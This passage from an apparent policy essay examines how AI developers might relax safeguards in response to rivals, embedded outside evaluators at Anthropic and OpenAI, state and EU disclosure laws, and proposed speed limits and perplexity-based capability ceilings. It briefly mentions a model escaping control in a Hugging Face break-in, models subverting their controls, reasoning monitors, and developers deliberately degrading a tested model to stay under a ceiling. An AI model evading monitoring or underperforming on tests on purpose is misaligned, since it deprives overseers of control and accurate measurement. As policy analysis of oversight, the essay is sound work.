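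Bank regulators release a buffer at once and rebuild it slowly, because banks need the capital in an emergency. Safeguards against misuse should instead be relaxed slowly and restored quickly. If C had withdrawn its model in May, A would never have relaxed its filters, and when C withdraws in September, A has only a week to respond. The drawback is that A keeps strict filters for four months while C sells a model without them. Since the leading American developers are usually a few months apart, A might rewrite its policy rather than wait. Slow relaxation therefore works only if amending the rule takes at least as long. A must also keep its old filters, and the staff who run them, ready for use.

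Public notice addresses cases where a company loosens its safeguards without announcing it, which can happen when OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group weighs other companies' deployments or when a uniqueness test like Meta's gives a new result. In its notice, A would name C's model, report the judge's finding, and state which safeguards it intends to weaken and when. Publishing the notice three months in advance would give researchers time to object and give C a chance to add filters, which would remove A's reason to loosen. But attackers would also learn where to find an unguarded model and which of A's safeguards will soon be weaker. A could give the details to a regulator and publish a summary, but the public would then have to trust the regulator's reading. Requiring reasons also doesn't guarantee restraint. American presidents kept raising the computer export threshold with justifications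 that GAO found inadequate.

An expiry date limits how long a relaxation can last if everyone stops checking whether it is still justified. If nobody noticed that C had withdrawn its model, A's relaxation would still lapse at the end of September, 90 days after it began, unless A proved its case again. The naval gun limit had no expiry provision, and it was never lowered again after it was raised.

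Renewal could become a formality. If each 90-day review has a 90 percent chance of renewing the relaxation after its trigger has gone, ending it takes an average of ten reviews, or about two and a half years. Lowering that chance to 20 percent cuts the average to less than four months. If C has published its model's weights, copies remain available, and reviewers would have to ask whether attackers still use a model that may by then be outdated.

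### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

The closest thing to an outside judge in 2026 is the embedded evaluator, an outside specialist who works inside an AI company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. Whether two companies' safeguards are comparable also depends on those controls, so nobody can settle it by questioning the companies' chatbots.

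Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. It gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may challenge these in public without revealing the redacted material.

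Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report, needs approval to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will be able to publish without approval but will have less access than METR. The aim, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is to close the gap between what a company and its evaluators understand about the company's systems.

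Anthropic made heavy cuts to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which it said were aimed at information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The assessment still gives its main conclusions about risk and includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they can't check the reasoning that depends on it.

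In September Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November offers less access. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and gave each a separate subject. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

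Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually clear about the pilot's limits. Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to study some of OpenAI's alignment tests and a handful of models, at least one of which is for internal use only. They can read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. An unredacted copy goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce accepts no payment and says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

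Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says it is essential that it can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good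 Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praised the choice of partners and the subjects, but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

Both companies choose their own evaluators, which would be a serious defect if the evaluators acted as judges. According to two unnamed people cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over the evaluators' reports as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

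None of the published terms calls for an evaluator to judge claims about competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave evaluators the job of verifying that a company follows its safety practices and commitments. On a generous reading, that includes Anthropic's commitment to delay while it has a clear lead. METR could check whether Anthropic had honestly recorded what it knew about its competitors, but not whether its beliefs about them were correct.

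METR will have people at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but its embedded team at Anthropic works in isolation, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). The companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. These barriers protect trade secrets, but they also prevent the comparison between companies that a relaxing clause needs. To get round them, each team could run the same tests of safeguards and publish only which company did better. That would reveal little about how either company trains its models. It would not help with C, which has let no evaluators in.

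### What disclosure laws add

California's SB 53 requires developers to give public notice only when they make a material change to their published frameworks. They must then publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The requirement covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must also review their frameworks every year. The law forbids them from making materially false statements about whether they are following their frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

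Suppose A relaxes its filters because of C. If its framework already has a clause that allows this, A can use it without changing the text, so the 30-day duty doesn't apply. A must publish a new risk summary before it deploys a new or substantially modified model, but weaker filters on an existing model might not count as a substantial modification. If the framework has no such clause, A can add one without anyone's approval, relax the filters at once, and explain the change up to 30 days later.

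SB 53 is more useful for enforcing the promises already in a framework. A developer must comply with its own framework, so a promise to consult an outside judge, keep to a floor or give three months' notice becomes legally binding until the developer amends it. A company that wanted to make its restraint credible could write all five features into its legal framework, including a delay before any amendment takes effect. The clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements is in its Preparedness Framework, not the document it wrote for regulators, so it is less clear that breaking the clause's conditions would break the law.

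ITPro reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, citing 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". A case about an amended framework would be harder, because the law requires developers to give reasons but sets no standard for how good those reasons must be.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law but also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, to assess large developers and report every year. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million. An office with permanent staff is better placed than a court to notice that a company has gradually weakened its safeguards.

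The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. They must give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to their frameworks, and to any update within five business days of confirming it. Each update must include a changelog that explains how and why the text changed. The AI Office therefore sees the full reasoning weeks before California's deadline.

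The Code also lets a signatory skip outside evaluation of a risk if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model whose risks the developer has already assessed and found acceptable. C's unfiltered model would not qualify as a reference, so A could not use C's careless release to justify skipping the evaluation. OpenAI's relaxing clause, by contrast, only requires a developer's model to be better than an unsafe one.

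### A wait before a model builds its successor

On 30 November Amodei proposed federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Under the speed limit, developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic is voluntarily trying the same idea with a 14-day wait.

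The wait begins when a model is finished, whatever competitors have done, so nobody has to judge a rival. It also applies to every American developer at once, so none can use the excuse that a domestic rival isn't waiting. Much depends on what counts as "significantly greater". Four successive improvements of 10 percent make a model 46 percent better, yet the developer might call each one too small to start a wait. A law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait.

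*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much time the rule would gain. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and advocates slowing it. The project's model generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
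|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of wide ranges, and they depend on the project's assumptions about how strongly AI will speed up its own development. The comparison between measures is probably more reliable than the absolute figures. By the same method, a single six-week delay to a pretraining run, during which research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. If he is roughly right, delaying developers' use of their models slows progress far more than delaying the start of one training run.

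### Limits that rise with confidence in safety

OpenAI's proposals would limit how capable models may become rather than how soon developers may use them. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone" (*OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026). He did not say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect (The Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*).

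Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea into two principles. The first is that developers should limit how far AI surpasses human abilities, and raise the limit as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that they should show their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each threshold (People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*).

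This time-varying rule has a better trigger than a rival's carelessness, because the limit rises when people understand more about safety. However, the part about human abilities could become circular. If people achieve more because they work with AI, their progress would justify more powerful AI, even if nobody had become better at controlling it.

OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

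perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. If it gives a quarter each time, its perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity is better. The expression inside the brackets, the logarithm of perplexity, is called the loss.

OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own internal code. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37 to 40 percent. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may emerge at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50 percent, but he doesn't know what they would be. He offers that range as an extrapolation, not the limit.

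Perplexity has advantages as a yardstick because it is a single number, changes fairly smoothly as models improve, and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how dangerous an ability is. OpenAI also published its own progress on the measure, even though that information is commercially sensitive, and Mowshowitz called this an excellent sign.

It is much less clear that perplexity tracks danger. As Exame explains, developers can make a model more capable after pretraining without changing the perplexity they measured at that stage. A developer close to the limit could stop pretraining and spend its money on later training, and the measurement would not reflect any of the gain. Perplexity on computer code is also a poor measure of what a model knows about biology. Two equally good programming models could score the same even if only one had seen texts on dangerous pathogens and could coach a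 novice on the subject.

Companies would also need a common test, because each uses different data and models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 25, but one splits it into 25 tokens and the other into 20. Their losses per token would be 1.00 and 1.25, a difference three times the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although neither model is better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this problem. Developers would still have an incentive to make their models look worse, because under a ceiling, unlike on most benchmarks, they gain from testing a version that predicts slightly badly. An outside evaluator would therefore have to choose the version and run the test.

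Pachocki acknowledges part of this and recommends combining perplexity with other measures. OpenAI also wants the first threshold to depend on monitorability, meaning whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. One milestone Pachocki suggests is an alternative to today's systems that read a model's reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Monitorability is more directly related to the danger than perplexity is, at least for models that might escape control, since the Hugging Face break-in involved a model that OpenAI was not monitoring.

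Monitorability would do little about C. A developer might monitor its model perfectly and still sell it without filters, or publish the weights and give up monitoring. C's model might also fall well below the capability limit. OpenAI's proposal therefore suits dangers that arise inside a company, and it would have to accompany rules on misuse.

OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be careful without losing ground (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)). These standards would work only if competitors joined, and an agreement among them could raise the same antitrust questions as a joint pause. It is also unclear whether a developer would still be bound by a limit after a rival crossed it, or who would decide when confidence in safety had grown enough to raise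 the limit. If each developer decided for itself, the most optimistic one would raise its limit first.

### Captured regulators and rivals in China

A regulator could settle those questions, but regulators can come to depend on the industry they oversee. The Commerce Department raised its computer threshold in 2002 to fit the industry's product forecast, which proved largely wrong. AI is at least as specialised, and an agency would need experts from the few companies it oversees.

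Amodei's plan contains some protection against this. As he words it, the agency can only lengthen the wait, so even an agency that gave in to developers couldn't go below the legal minimum. He wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply (Mowshowitz quotes both passages and agrees with them). A company would then have to win over several states and their courts as well as one agency. The plan is weaker where it lets the government block training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Amodei asks for a defined process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", but Lifland doubts that the current science of risk assessment can keep such decisions from being contested. Lifland still supports the power because he trusts companies even less to weigh their own risks.

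An American law can't make Chinese developers wait. Amodei puts the American lead at six to 12 months. If the wait delayed the most advanced systems by 3.5 to five months and China lost no time, it would use up 29 to 83 percent of that lead. He says the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to slow China. Mowshowitz lists three bills that Amodei supports to do this, including the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. Their effect would depend on export controls that the US government has often changed.

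The AI Futures Project thinks the plan is too weak. Lifland doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, so he thinks getting to very low risk would take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

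The project also prefers a different domestic rule, a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors could count chips and hours more easily than decide whether a model's safeguards had kept up with its abilities. Better methods would let developers do more under the same cap, so a regulator would still have to lower it periodically.

The disagreement is partly over how much time safety research needs, which nobody can measure in advance. But a wait of 60 to 90 days looks modest even by Amodei's standard. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, the wait would gain less than half a year. To gain the time he asked for, the agency would have to use its power to lengthen the wait, probably to many months, while Chinese developers were catching up.
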